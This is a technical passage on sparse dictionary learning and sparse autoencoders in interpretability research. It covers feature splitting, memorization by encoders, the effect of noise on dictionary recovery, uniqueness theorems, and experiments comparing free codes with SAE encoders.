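The same calculation helps explain feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad atom with several narrower ones. In a well-known example from Bricken and colleagues, a small dictionary had one atom for text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had separate atoms for the digits, the letters, and stretches that encode ordinary characters.

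Dorrell concludes that, under the dictionary learning objective, splitting continues until every ray has its own atom, even after the dictionary is large enough to hold all the network's features. Continued splitting is therefore weak evidence that a network has more features to find, since splitting improves the objective even on data with no features.

The benefit of giving each activation its own atom shrinks quickly as the activations get closer together. Suppose two activations of length r share an atom that points midway between them, at a small angle φ (in radians) from each. Each activation's loss is then about r(r − λ)φ² higher than if it had its own atom. For r = 1, λ = 0.1 and activations six degrees apart, this difference is about 1.3% of the loss. Halving the angle reduces the difference to a quarter. For this reason alone, training may stop well before reaching one atom per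 data point, and most SAEs have far too few atoms to approach that limit.

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) show that counting nonzero coefficients creates the same incentive. Suppose two features, A and B, are each either present or absent. With one atom for each, the average L0 is the probability of A plus the probability of B. A third atom for "A and B together" replaces two coefficients with one whenever both occur, so the average L0 falls by the probability that they occur together. If the features are independent and each is present in one input in ten, the third atom lowers the average L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 without adding any information about the input.

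Ayonrinde and his coauthors also compared SAEs of different widths on MNIST images, choosing settings that gave the same error on test images. Atoms in the widest and sparsest SAEs resembled whole digits from the dataset. At intermediate widths, they looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The whole-digit atoms looked similar to memorized examples, but they rebuilt new images as well as the strokes did.

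They propose instead choosing the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits. They allot each nonzero coefficient 7 bits for its value and log₂ m bits to identify its atom. An SAE on the language model GPT-2 with 25,000 atoms and an L0 of 65 then needs about 1,405 bits per token. For the memorizing extreme, they imagined an atom for every possible input of 128 tokens and reported 13,993 bits. However, they multiplied two terms that their formula adds, and adding them gives about 2,006 bits.

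A dictionary that only memorizes its training data would score much better by this measure. Identifying one of 8 billion atoms takes 33 bits, so each code would need only about 40 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the dictionary as having a fixed size that becomes negligible as the dataset grows, but a memorizing dictionary grows with the dataset. Storing its atoms at the same precision takes another 5,376 bits per activation, as many as it takes to send the original 768 numbers. Description length therefore penalizes this kind of memorization only if it includes the bits used to store the dictionary.

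## Theory for dictionaries smaller than the dataset

The dictionaries that researchers train on language models are far too small to store every data point. The largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had 131,072 atoms, with about 61,000 training activations per atom. Even if every atom were a copy of a training activation, fewer than 0.002% of the activations would have their own atom.

The lower bound on the loss still holds when the dictionary is smaller than the dataset, but no dictionary can reach it for most of the activations, because each atom has to help reconstruct many of them. The atoms may still not be features of the network, since the loss can also favour atoms that represent clusters of similar activations or common combinations of features.

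### Clusters and repeated inputs

If each code may use only one atom, sparse coding becomes a form of clustering. Each activation x goes to the atom a whose line passes closest to it. The best coefficient is the inner product a·x, which leaves a squared error of ‖x‖² − (a·x)². The best atom for a group of activations is therefore the group's leading singular vector, the direction that maximises the sum of (a·x)² over the group. If a group has only one member, the atom is that member scaled to length 1.

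With two atoms and one-hot codes, one of the best solutions for the activations (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1) uses one atom to memorize (2, 1) exactly. The other atom represents both (1, 1) and (1, 2) by an average direction between them, (0.53, 0.85). The squared error is about 0.15, or 1.2% of the total squared length of the activations.

One-hot codes work badly in high dimensions unless the data are clustered. If activations pointed in uniformly random directions in 512 dimensions, a code that picked one of 131,072 atoms could explain only about 4% of their variance. Doubling the number of atoms would add about 0.3 percentage points.

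Clustering is the right method if each activation contains only one feature. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) works through this case. One activation per true atom is enough to determine the whole dictionary, as long as the learned dictionary has the same number of atoms. These activations point in different directions, so no two can share a learned atom, and each learned atom must line up with exactly one true atom. The learned dictionary therefore memorizes the activations and also correctly recovers the true atoms.

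Repeated inputs can bring the number of distinct activations below the number of atoms, even in a huge dataset. A language model begins by replacing each token with a stored vector, its embedding. Before the model adds information about position, the number of distinct vectors cannot exceed the vocabulary size. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a dictionary of 131,072 atoms could store each embedding as its own atom and reconstruct the embeddings of billions of tokens without error from one-hot codes. It would do equally well on new text. But the dictionary would only copy the model's embedding table, and would not separate features that several embeddings share, such as being plural.

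GPT-2 then adds one of 1,024 position vectors, which raises the number of possible vectors to about 51 million. In later layers, vectors usually repeat exactly only when a passage repeats.

### Atoms for combinations of features

Using one atom for two features that occur together saves one coefficient, and a code that uses several such atoms saves more. If a dictionary had an atom for every pair of features, it could use only k atoms to code an activation that contains 2k features.

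If features are either on or off, one atom per pair is enough, so 499,500 atoms cover every pair of 1,000 features. Each pair needs several atoms when feature strengths vary, because a single atom fixes the ratio between the two strengths. For two features at right angles with positive strengths, eight evenly spread atoms keep the squared error below 1% of the squared length of any mixture. Covering all the pairs this way takes about 4 million atoms, but storing only the most frequent pairs can still improve a smaller dictionary.

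Atoms that mix features can lower the loss even when the dictionary has no more atoms than there are features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 features active on average. They trained an SAE with 50 atoms but set its L0 to 5. Its atoms mixed features that tended to occur together, and its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0.

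They trained on 15 million samples, so more data would not have helped. They also proved that when L0 is below the true value, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error. In a smaller experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2, they started an SAE at the true solution and set L0 to 1.8. Training moved four of the five atoms away from the true solution.

This experiment used SAEs, but the same incentive would exist with free codes. The true features were at right angles, so the encoder already computed the best code for the true dictionary. Free codes could therefore have lowered the error only for the mixed dictionary.

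Dorrell obtains a more favourable result with the L1 penalty, which does not fix L0 in advance. He derives a condition that every locally optimal dictionary must satisfy. Features that switch on and off independently satisfy this condition whatever the angle between their atoms, but two features that are never off together violate it if their atoms point in similar directions. Training a dictionary of two atoms on artificial data confirmed both predictions. The true atoms can therefore be a stable solution even when a wider dictionary could reach a lower loss.

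### Noise can favour the wrong dictionary

Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding Data Helps*, proved that the true dictionary can lose to a larger one even with infinitely many samples and perfectly optimised free codes. They assumed that each data point is

x = Az + ε

where A is a true dictionary of p atoms in d dimensions, z is a code with at most k nonzero coefficients, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. The learned dictionary, B, is over-realized, meaning that it has more atoms than A. Its score is the expected squared error when every data point receives the best possible code with at most k atoms.

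The theorem allows any distribution of z, but it needs three conditions on A and k:

- Any combination of up to 2k true atoms has nearly the length it would have if the atoms were at right angles. This is the restricted isometry property.
- k is much smaller than d/log p.
- The true atoms together cover all directions of the space reasonably well.

Under these conditions, if B is allowed enough atoms, some B has a lower expected error than A by an amount of order kσ². The average squared distance from a true atom to the nearest atom of B is at least of order σ². The effect persists with a stronger signal, although B may then need more atoms.

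The first step of the proof is to estimate how much the true dictionary's reconstruction error falls when codes use 2k atoms instead of k. With the best k atoms, the residual still has a squared length of order dσ², because most of the noise remains. Another k atoms can remove at least about k/d of this by matching chance patterns in the noise, which reduces the squared error by order kσ².

B obtains nearly the same gain with only k atoms. The 2k true atoms can be split into k pairs, and each pair's contribution lies in the plane that its two atoms span. B covers every such plane with a fine grid of atoms, called a net, so one atom of B can replace each pair. If the grid is fine enough, the loss of precision is smaller than the gain from the extra fitting.

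There are about p²/2 planes. If the signal has bounded length and the noise variance is not far below 1/d, the proof uses on the order of d grid points per plane, which gives a dictionary of order p²d. For p = 1,000 true atoms and d = 512, that is 512 million atoms, ignoring constant factors. This dictionary would be about 3,900 times the size of Bricken and colleagues' largest, and their dataset would contain fewer than 16 activations per atom.

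This number is sufficient but probably not necessary. The grid in the proof covers positions in each plane, but an atom with a free coefficient only has to point in the right direction. Covering the directions takes on the order of √d atoms per plane, or about 23 instead of 512. This reduces the total to roughly 23 million atoms, still more than 170 times the size of the largest dictionary used by Bricken and colleagues.

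The guaranteed error in the true atoms is also small. With a noise variance of 1/512, a squared distance of that order corresponds to an angle of about 2.5 degrees. The grid in the proof includes a close neighbour of each true atom, so the dictionary contains near-copies of the true features, but among hundreds of millions of mixtures.

Chidambaram and colleagues call this overfitting, but it differs from storing training examples. With infinitely many samples, there is no finite training set to store. B also beats A on new data, so comparing training and test error would not reveal the problem.

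### Hiding part of each data point

The proposed remedy is to hide some coordinates of each data point. Orthogonal matching pursuit computes the code from the visible coordinates alone, and the loss counts only the error on the hidden ones. Because the noise is independent across coordinates, fitting the noise in the visible coordinates does not help predict the hidden ones.

*The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026), a later analysis of simple linear autoencoders, shows that masking removes the reward for a coordinate's own variance and leaves only the reward for its correlations with other coordinates. Independent noise adds to the variances but not to the correlations.

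Chidambaram and colleagues proved that, as the signal grows relative to the noise, the masked loss of the true dictionary approaches the lowest possible value. They assumed Gaussian coefficients and little overlap between the visible parts of the true atoms; with k = 5, the inner products between those parts must stay below 1/9. The theorem does not show that every dictionary with a low masked loss is close to the true one, or that training will find the true dictionary.

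The main experiment used 1,000 training points in 100 dimensions, each generated from five of 200 true atoms. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, so the noise vector was about as long as the signal vector. Dictionaries of 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 atoms were trained five times each, with 500 passes over the data. Masked training hid a new random set of 10 coordinates at each step.

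Training started from either fresh samples from the same process or the true atoms plus extra samples. With both starting points, ordinary training moved the dictionary further from the true atoms at every size above 200. Masked training recovered the true atoms better, and its advantage grew with dictionary size. When the starting dictionary included the true atoms, masked training's error stayed nearly constant across sizes.

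The advantage depended on the noise. With 1,000 atoms and a noise standard deviation of 0.01, both methods recovered the true atoms almost perfectly, despite starting from samples in some runs. They did so even though the dictionary had one atom for every training point and could have memorized them all. However, the recovery score depends only on whether each of the 200 true atoms has a close match, so the other 800 atoms do not affect it.

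The experiments support masking but do not test the theorem about unlimited data. In this setting p²d is 4 million, but the largest dictionary had 1,000 atoms and the training set had 1,000 points. Ordinary overfitting to a small sample could explain the results.

Masking does not rule out exact storage either. If an atom is a copy of a training point, the visible coordinates can identify the atom, which then gives the hidden coordinates exactly, so a memorizing dictionary can have zero masked loss on its training data. Masked training that started from samples improved recovery at every dictionary size except 1,000, where there were as many atoms as training points.

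Neural activations pose a further difficulty because the part that a good dictionary leaves unexplained may be real structure, and its coordinates may be correlated. Masking can still be useful in practice. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that training with a masking objective made SAE features work better on data unlike the training data, though explained variance generally fell as masking increased.

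### When extra atoms help

Without noise, the true dictionary has zero error, so a larger one cannot have lower error. Sulam, You and Zhu (2020), in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, found that extra atoms can make the true ones easier to recover in this setting.

In one experiment, data were generated from 70 atoms in 50 dimensions, with three atoms in each data point. Dictionaries of 70 to 500 atoms were trained on 300 points and tested on 1,000 new ones, and the experiment was repeated 20 times. As dictionary size increased, training and test errors initially fell and the learned atoms came closer to the true ones. Beyond some size, the dictionary fitted the training points perfectly while the test error rose. More training data reduced this overfitting.

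Sulam and colleagues also found a way to remove the surplus atoms. After they trained 100 atoms on 500 points, each learned atom was either very close to a true atom or clearly different from all of them, and the close ones were used much more often. Keeping only the 70 most frequently used atoms gave better recovery than training 70 atoms from the start.

They suspected that a larger dictionary helps because it provides more initial guesses. But when they restarted training with only the surviving atoms, reset to their initial values, the results were worse, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The benefit of extra atoms shrank gradually as noise increased, which fits the results of Chidambaram and colleagues. The benefit was also smaller with an L1 penalty or K-SVD.

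To explain the role of sample size, Sulam and colleagues use an earlier bound on the difference between training loss and expected loss. For a dictionary of m atoms and N data points, the difference is at most a constant times

√(dm log N / N).

This bound covers free codes, because both losses use the best code for each data point. It applies to every dictionary of the given size at once. With enough data per atom, free codes therefore cannot do much better on the training set than on new data. A dictionary can still be wrong on both, as in the theorem about noise.

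The square root is about 0.44 for the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues and about 0.08 for their dictionary of 4,096 atoms. In the experiment with 300 points, it is 8.2 at the true size of 70 atoms. These values show how much the ratio of data to atoms matters, but they are not error estimates because the constant is unknown. They also suggest that the bound is pessimistic, since dictionaries recovered true atoms in the 300-point experiment, where the bound gives almost no guarantee.

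### When the dictionary is unique

Uniqueness theorems give conditions under which any dictionary that reconstructs the data sparsely enough must match the true one except in the order, sign and length of its atoms. Hillar and Sommer assume noiseless data, codes with at most k nonzero coefficients (k-sparse codes), and a learned dictionary with exactly as many atoms as the true one. They also assume that the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition, meaning that no two different k-sparse codes produce the same data point.

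The proof relies on having many more data points than possible choices of atoms. There are only so many ways to choose k atoms from a dictionary of m, so if the data contain enough points from one set of k true atoms, several of these points must share the same set of k learned atoms. The two sets must then span the same subspace. Repeating this for every set and comparing where the subspaces intersect isolates the individual atoms. A dictionary that stores combinations of true atoms fails because it has too few atoms to store them all.

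The amount of data in these proofs can be enormous. The table uses 1,000 true atoms with five active in each data point.

| Theorem | Noise | Size of learned dictionary | Data points sufficient for uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, random coefficients | None | Exactly the true size | About 50 trillion |
| Spielman and colleagues | None | The true size, which must equal the dimension | About 7,000 times a constant |
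| Garfinkle and Hillar | Small and bounded | Exactly the true size for full recovery | About 33 quadrillion |

The middle row comes from *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012), which shows that recovery needs only about m log m data points when the codes are chosen randomly and the dictionary is not overcomplete. The huge numbers elsewhere in the table are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with less data than their estimates call for.

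The condition on dictionary size is harder to meet for a trained network because its true number of features is unknown. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) allow for both noise and an overestimate of this number. They point out that dictionary size still needs some upper limit, since a dictionary with one atom per data point is always a trivial solution.

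The theorem's guarantee weakens quickly as the dictionary grows. Suppose the true atoms are arranged in a circle and the data contain enough examples of every run of five neighbours. Each learned atom beyond the true number then lowers the number of guaranteed true atoms by four. With 1,000 true atoms, the theorem guarantees 600 if the dictionary has 1,100 atoms and none if it has 1,250. Better arrangements of the data can extend the guarantee to larger dictionaries, but when data points combine two or more atoms, it always drops to zero before the dictionary reaches twice the true size.

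Neither result determines whether the best dictionary contains the true atoms when its size is between that limit and the order of p²d atoms in the proof by Chidambaram and colleagues. An SAE or a dictionary with free codes could easily fall in this range.

Finding the same dictionary twice also does not guarantee finding the same codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder can be replaced by an equally accurate one that activates different atoms on some inputs. The codes are nearly unique if the dictionary approximately preserves lengths for the combinations of atoms that occur in the data. Nelson and colleagues check only those combinations, because checking every possible set of k atoms is infeasible for a large dictionary.

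## What an encoder can and cannot prevent

A constrained encoder prevents memorization of the training data only if it cannot produce the memorizing codes. It computes every code with the same simple function, so the codes cannot be chosen separately for each example, as free codes can. For many datasets, however, a single linear layer with a ReLU is enough to produce the memorizing codes.

### An encoder that stores its training data

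Take N distinct activations x₁, …, x_N, each of length 1, and let t be the largest inner product between any two of them. Since the activations are distinct, t is less than 1. Give the autoencoder one latent for each activation, where a latent is one row of the encoder matrix together with its offset and ReLU. Latent i has weights xᵢ/(1 − t), offset −t/(1 − t) and atom xᵢ, so its output for an activation x is

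cᵢ = ReLU((xᵢ·x − t) / (1 − t)).

If x is xᵢ itself, the inner product and the output are both 1. For any other training activation, the inner product is at most t, so the fraction is zero or negative and the output is 0. Every training activation therefore gets a one-hot code, and the decoder reconstructs it exactly.

When the reconstruction has no offset, this autoencoder can also reach the lowest training loss that any dictionary and any method of computing codes can achieve under the L1 penalty. For activations of length 1, the best coefficient in the earlier proof was 1 − λ, and multiplying all the encoder's weights and offsets by 1 − λ produces it. There is therefore no amortisation gap on the training data.

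The three activations from the earlier example, scaled to length 1, are about (0.71, 0.71), (0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, 0.45). The first has an inner product of 0.949 with each of the others, and the other two have an inner product of 0.8, so t is about 0.949. Each latent's weights are its activation multiplied by 19.5, and each offset is −18.5. Before the ReLU, the latent for (0.45, 0.89) gives 0, 1 and −2.9 on the three activations in order, so after the ReLU it responds only to its own activation.

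When activations differ in length, a more general condition applies. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) and zero on the other. It can be active on one training activation and no others only if some hyperplane separates that activation from the rest. Such a hyperplane exists exactly when the activation is not a weighted average of the others.

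The original activations (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1) are the corners of a triangle, so they meet this condition. For an activation (u, v), the latents ReLU(3 − u − v), ReLU(v − 1) and ReLU(u − 1) each equal 1 on one of the three activations and 0 on the other two. Multiplying each latent by the length of its activation gives the coefficient that reconstructs that activation exactly.

Adding (5, 0) and (0, 5), as in the earlier five-point example, makes the construction fail. The activation (1, 2) is now a weighted average of (1, 1), (0, 5) and (5, 0), with weights 2/3, 4/15 and 1/15, so any latent active on it must also be active on at least one of those three. A ReLU encoder therefore cannot memorize all five activations with one-hot codes, although free codes can.

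A TopK encoder with k = 1 can produce the exact one-hot code for the five activations. The activations, scaled to length 1, serve as both the encoder's rows and the atoms, and there are no offsets. Each activation has its largest inner product with the row that points in its own direction, and that inner product equals the activation's length. TopK keeps only this value. The construction works for any dataset in which every activation lies on a different ray.

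The hyperplane condition also excludes fewer points in high dimensions than in two dimensions. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) shows that for 2.7 million points drawn uniformly from a 100-dimensional ball, the probability that every point can be separated from all the others by a hyperplane is above 0.99. The number of points the paper's bound allows grows exponentially with dimension, reaching 8 billion at about 150 dimensions. These figures don't apply directly to network activations, which are not uniformly distributed, but a ReLU encoder may still be able to isolate a very large number of activations in 512 dimensions.

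### Memorization in trained autoencoders

These constructions show that memorizing encoders exist, but not that training produces them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, studied a closely related case, a ReLU autoencoder with one hidden layer and no offsets, trained to remove noise from its input. They proved that if there are at least as many hidden units as training points, and every pair of training points has a negative inner product, the loss has a local minimum in which the encoder and decoder weights are scaled copies of the training points. The codes at this minimum are nearly one-hot, even though the loss has no sparsity penalty.

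The condition on inner products is restrictive because at most d + 1 vectors in d dimensions can all have negative inner products with one another. The theorem therefore covers at most 513 activations in 512 dimensions. It could cover more if the encoder had offsets, since the argument could then use ordinary separation by hyperplanes, as Zhang, Li and colleagues note.

Their experiments help separate the effect of the encoder from that of the amount of data. When they trained a ReLU autoencoder on five images of faces, its encoder weights became copies of those faces, whereas the weights of one trained on 10,000 images captured general statistics of the dataset. Both models had a constrained encoder, so the encoder alone cannot explain why only one avoided memorization.

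This matches the theory. With far fewer hidden units than training points, and data in well-separated clusters, there is a local minimum in which groups of units represent the main directions of variation within each cluster. But if one cluster consists of many copies of the same point, the autoencoder can memorize that point while representing the other clusters by their general structure. A large dataset of activations therefore does not prevent an SAE from memorizing a vector that occurs very often, such as the embedding of a common token.

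Earlier work had found a different kind of memorization in autoencoders without sparse codes. In *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders*, Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues (2019) repeatedly fed an autoencoder's output back in as its input. In networks with many more parameters than they needed to fit the data, this usually ended at a training example, even when it began with a new image. A 14-layer network trained on 20 handwritten digits turned arbitrary images into a training digit in a single pass.

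Radhakrishnan and colleagues distinguished this behaviour from overfitting. An autoencoder can reproduce almost any input accurately and still pull inputs very slightly towards the training examples. *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019), a follow-up paper, concluded that low error on test data may be a poor definition of generalization for autoencoders.

Repeatedly feeding an autoencoder's output back in as input would not reveal memorization in the SAE constructed above. Suppose the input is the stored activation (0.71, 0.71) shortened by 1%. The large encoder weights magnify the discrepancy, so the first output is about 19% shorter than the stored activation, and a second pass returns zero. The iteration moves away from the training example even though that example is an atom in the dictionary.

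### What the encoder restricts

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the restriction by dividing the encoder into two steps. The encoder first computes v = Wx + b, then replaces v with the nearest vector in a set of allowed codes, an operation called projection. For ReLU, the allowed codes are those with no negative entries. For TopK, they must also have at most k nonzero entries. If v is (1, −0.5, 2), ReLU returns (1, 0, 2) and TopK with k = 1 returns (0, 0, 2).

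The projection finds the code closest to v, whereas free codes are chosen to minimise the error in rebuilding x plus the sparsity penalty. Training an SAE therefore means solving the dictionary learning problem with the extra constraint that every code must come from this two-step function. The constraint removes some solutions, but not necessarily the memorizing ones.

An encoder limits the possible solutions by restricting where each latent can be active. A ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if a hyperplane separates that concept from the others. TopK favours concepts that occupy different ranges of directions and gives each the same number of active latents. The two memorizing constructions are special cases in which each "concept" is a single training activation.

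The limits that block memorization can therefore also prevent an SAE from finding real structure. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on clusters of points in a plane. When no straight line separated a cluster from the others, no latent in the ReLU SAEs picked it out well. For the same reason, a ReLU latent cannot isolate the activation (1, 2) in the five-point example.

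Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder, SpaDE, that measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned points and can respond to a small region around each one. This flexibility let it pick out both clusters in the test. It could also let SpaDE isolate any training activation, even one surrounded by others, if its learned points were the training activations themselves.

### Related codes for nearby activations

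An encoder applies the same function to all activations, which limits how much the codes of nearby activations can differ. If two activations are a distance δ apart, a ReLU latent's outputs for them can differ by at most δ times the length of its weight vector. A latent therefore needs large weights to isolate an activation from its close neighbours.

Suppose three activations of length 1 lie on an arc, with the middle one at an angle θ from each neighbour. The point halfway between the neighbours has the same direction as the middle activation and length cos θ, so the two are 1 − cos θ apart. If a latent's value before the ReLU is 1 at the middle activation and at most 0 at both neighbours, it is also at most 0 at the halfway point, so the weight vector must have length at least 1/(1 − cos θ). This minimum is 19.5 in the three-point example, which is exactly the length the construction uses,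 and about 6,600 when the neighbours are one degree away.

The usual SAE loss does not penalize large encoder weights, so its global optimum can include them. Training may still fail to reach such weights, especially if they start small or if the researcher adds a penalty on their size. This is a practical obstacle to memorizing closely packed activations, and free codes do not face it.

The shared function also affects how new activations are reconstructed. For a vector of length 1 halfway between the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.45, 0.89), the memorizing encoder activates both corresponding latents at about 0.75, and the reconstruction is 48% too long. For (1, 0), no latent is active and the reconstruction is zero. Free codes with the same three atoms could reconstruct both vectors exactly if negative coefficients are allowed. An encoder that fails to prevent memorization may therefore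 still make it easier to detect with held-out data.

### Counting adjustable numbers

An encoder has m(d + 1) adjustable numbers, about 2.1 million in the earlier comparison, while free codes have mN coefficients, about 33 trillion. Free codes therefore seem far more prone to overfitting.

However, the encoder's parameter count is constant only if the number of latents, m, is constant. A memorizing encoder has one latent for each of the N training activations, so it has N(d + 1) parameters, more than the Nd numbers in the data it stores.

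The total for free codes, by contrast, overstates how many settings a researcher can carry over to new data. Once the dictionary and λ are fixed, the loss determines the best code for each activation, apart from ties, so the coefficients are not extra settings. Only the dictionary, with md numbers, remains after training, while an SAE has both a dictionary of the same size and an encoder. Accordingly, the generalization bound that Sulam and colleagues used depends on the size of the dictionary and the number of data points, but has no separate term for the number of coefficients.

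A small dictionary limits memorization whichever method computes the codes. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained could hold less than 0.002% of their training activations. To measure the encoder's effect, an experiment would have to hold the activations and the number of atoms constant.

### Very wide dictionaries

Theoretical results about free codes can still apply when an encoder computes the codes. Dorrell remarks that his reformulations of dictionary learning still hold for a ReLU encoder. One of them depends on being able to double the length of an atom and halve its coefficients. An encoder can halve the coefficients by halving the latent's weights and offset, because halving the input to a ReLU halves its output.

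The encoder constraint also leaves the problem convex in Q, the matrix of inner products between codes, when the dictionary is wide enough. Dividing the outputs of two encoders by √2 and concatenating their latents gives codes whose inner products are the averages of those from the original encoders. Other weightings work the same way, so any weighted average of two achievable matrices is also achievable, given enough latents.

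Even when the problem is convex, the encoder may change the optimum by excluding the Q that free codes would choose, as with the five activations. It does not exclude the memorizing solution if hyperplanes can isolate every activation. Dorrell points out that when the atoms are at right angles, an ordinary SAE can solve the free-code problem exactly. The best nonnegative coefficient for each atom is then its inner product with the activation minus a fixed amount, or zero if the result is negative, which is what a ReLU latent computes. This result does not apply to overcomplete dictionaries, because their atoms cannot all be at right angles.

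### Can the network read what a solver finds?

A separate argument for simple encoders is that free codes may be too strong and find features that the network cannot access. However, a simple encoder can still memorize. Each latent in the memorizing ReLU encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, so the network's next layer could easily compute it, but a latent that is easy to compute is not necessarily a feature that the network uses.

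The argument relies on the NP-hardness of finding the sparsest code, which is a result about the hardest cases. Practical solvers such as matching pursuit and FISTA can find the sparsest code when it is sparse enough and the atoms overlap little, though they do not solve every case. A network might solve the same cases without being able to solve the general problem.

A single-layer encoder is enough in some cases. In *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analysed an encoder whose weights are the true feature directions, followed by a ReLU. If the inner product between any two directions is at most ε in absolute value, the expected squared reconstruction error is of order ε². Their proof also relies on none of these inner products being positive, which is possible for at most 2d directions in d dimensions,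 or 1,024 directions in 512 dimensions. An encoder with offsets can handle more directions, because the offsets can remove the effect of small positive inner products.

How well an encoder separates present from absent features depends on how many are active at once. Consider 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, with k features present at strength 1. The inner product of the activation with any one feature's direction includes interference from the others, with a standard deviation of about √(k/512). If five features are present, this is about 0.1, and a cutoff of 0.5 separates present from absent features almost perfectly. If 60 are present, it is about 0.34, and the same cutoff misses about four of them and wrongly accepts about 290 absent features. Trained encoder weights could do better than the raw directions, but a solver can also account for features it has already found before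 looking for others.

Nelson and colleagues doubt that the usual encoder is expressive enough to learn the solutions of the sparse coding problem. They cite earlier work in which approximating these solutions well required a specialised recurrent network, which applies the same operation repeatedly, even though the training data included the correct codes.

A language model, however, has many layers. Each step of FISTA resembles a network layer, since it applies a linear map and then sets negative values to zero. Dorrell notes that adding recurrent connections to a standard SAE encoder is enough to reach the optimal codes. A deep network could in principle carry out several such steps, although its layers also perform other computations and this argument doesn't show that trained networks use them this way. The features that a solver finds and a one-layer encoder misses could therefore include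 some that the network reads over several layers and some that it never reads.

Commenters on Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a forum post about combining dictionaries, disagreed about how simple an encoder should be. One argued that the real goal is to solve the sparse coding problem separately for each activation, and that a one-layer encoder is too weak to do this and probably adds substantial error. They suggested adding layers to the encoder or discouraging atoms from pointing in similar directions. A reply called the encoder's simplicity "in some ways a feature, not a bug", because a language model could not easily extract what a deep encoder finds. The first commenter answered that a single layer was too conservative, since the model does not have to extract everything in one step, and wondered how much a second layer would help.

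The commenter has the better case on access. The network's depth gives no reason to stop at exactly one layer, and a two-layer encoder would still be one function shared by all activations. But a second layer would weaken the protection against memorization. In the five-point example, no single ReLU latent can isolate (1, 2), while the two-layer function

ReLU(1 − ReLU(v − 2) − ReLU(2 − v))

gives 1 on (1, 2) and 0 on the other four activations. Gorban and Tyukin found a similar gain in high dimensions from using two linear conditions instead of one. For a random point among 70 million billion in a 100-dimensional ball, the probability that two conditions fail to isolate it is below 5 in a billion.

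## Experiments comparing free codes with encoders

Some experiments learn the dictionary with free codes, alternating between updating the codes and updating the atoms. Others take the finished dictionary of an SAE, discard its encoder and solve for better codes. Only experiments that learn the dictionary can test the claim that free codes overfit, because the atoms of a finished dictionary cannot change to match training examples. Re-solving the codes for a finished dictionary measures the amortisation gap and helps show whether an SAE's errors come from its encoder or its atoms.

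The comparison is clearest on artificial data, where the experimenter knows the true atoms and codes.

### A gap that one layer cannot close

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an SAE's encoder cannot recover every sparse code, even when an ideal solver could. The proof assumes that each activation combines at most K features, with K at least 2, that there are more features than dimensions, and that the atoms overlap little enough for sparse codes to be unique.

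In the earlier example of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, an encoder that projects onto the three directions and applies a ReLU recovers any single feature exactly. But if the first two features are both present with strength 1, the values before the ReLU are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the encoder returns (1/2, 1/2, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). Doubling the weights would correct this case but give the wrong answer for single features. A solver that finds the nonnegative code with the smallest L1 sum that reconstructs the activation returns (1, 1, 0).

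The general proof works the same way. To encode every single feature and every pair correctly, each latent must be exactly zero before the ReLU whenever a different feature is present alone. Its weight vector must therefore be orthogonal to every feature direction except its own. This requires the feature directions to be linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space has at most d linearly independent directions. Offsets do not help, because the output must be correct at every feature strength.

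O'Neill and his coauthors describe this as a worst-case result. It requires exact codes for every possible combination, so it does not establish how large the gap is on typical data. The memorizing encoder constructed earlier has no gap on its training data, but this does not contradict the theorem, because that encoder only has to produce one-hot codes for N particular activations, while the theorem covers pairs of features at every strength.

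### Recovery scores on small artificial datasets

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated 2,048 data points from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active in each point. They kept half the points for testing, which left 64 training points per true atom. Their main score was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, they paired each true feature with one learned coefficient, correlated the two across data points, and averaged the absolute correlations, so a perfect match scores 1. They also used the MCC to compare learned atoms with true ones.

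They tested four methods:

- an SAE with the usual one-layer encoder
- an autoencoder whose encoder has an extra hidden layer (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP)
- sparse coding, which learns the dictionary with free codes
- an SAE whose codes they optimised again after training

They first trained each encoder with the true codes as targets. The widest MLP, with 1,024 hidden units, scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features (20 active) in 200 dimensions and 500,000 data points. When they supplied the true dictionary instead of the true codes, the re-optimised codes scored highest.

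In the comparison relevant to overfitting, each method had to learn both the codes and the dictionary. Sparse coding's codes scored more than 10% higher than those of the other methods, and its dictionary scored about 10% higher than the SAE's. Sparse coding also beat the SAE at almost every combination of feature count and dimension tested, with three or nine active features. When a few features were common and most were rare, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding's lead narrowed.

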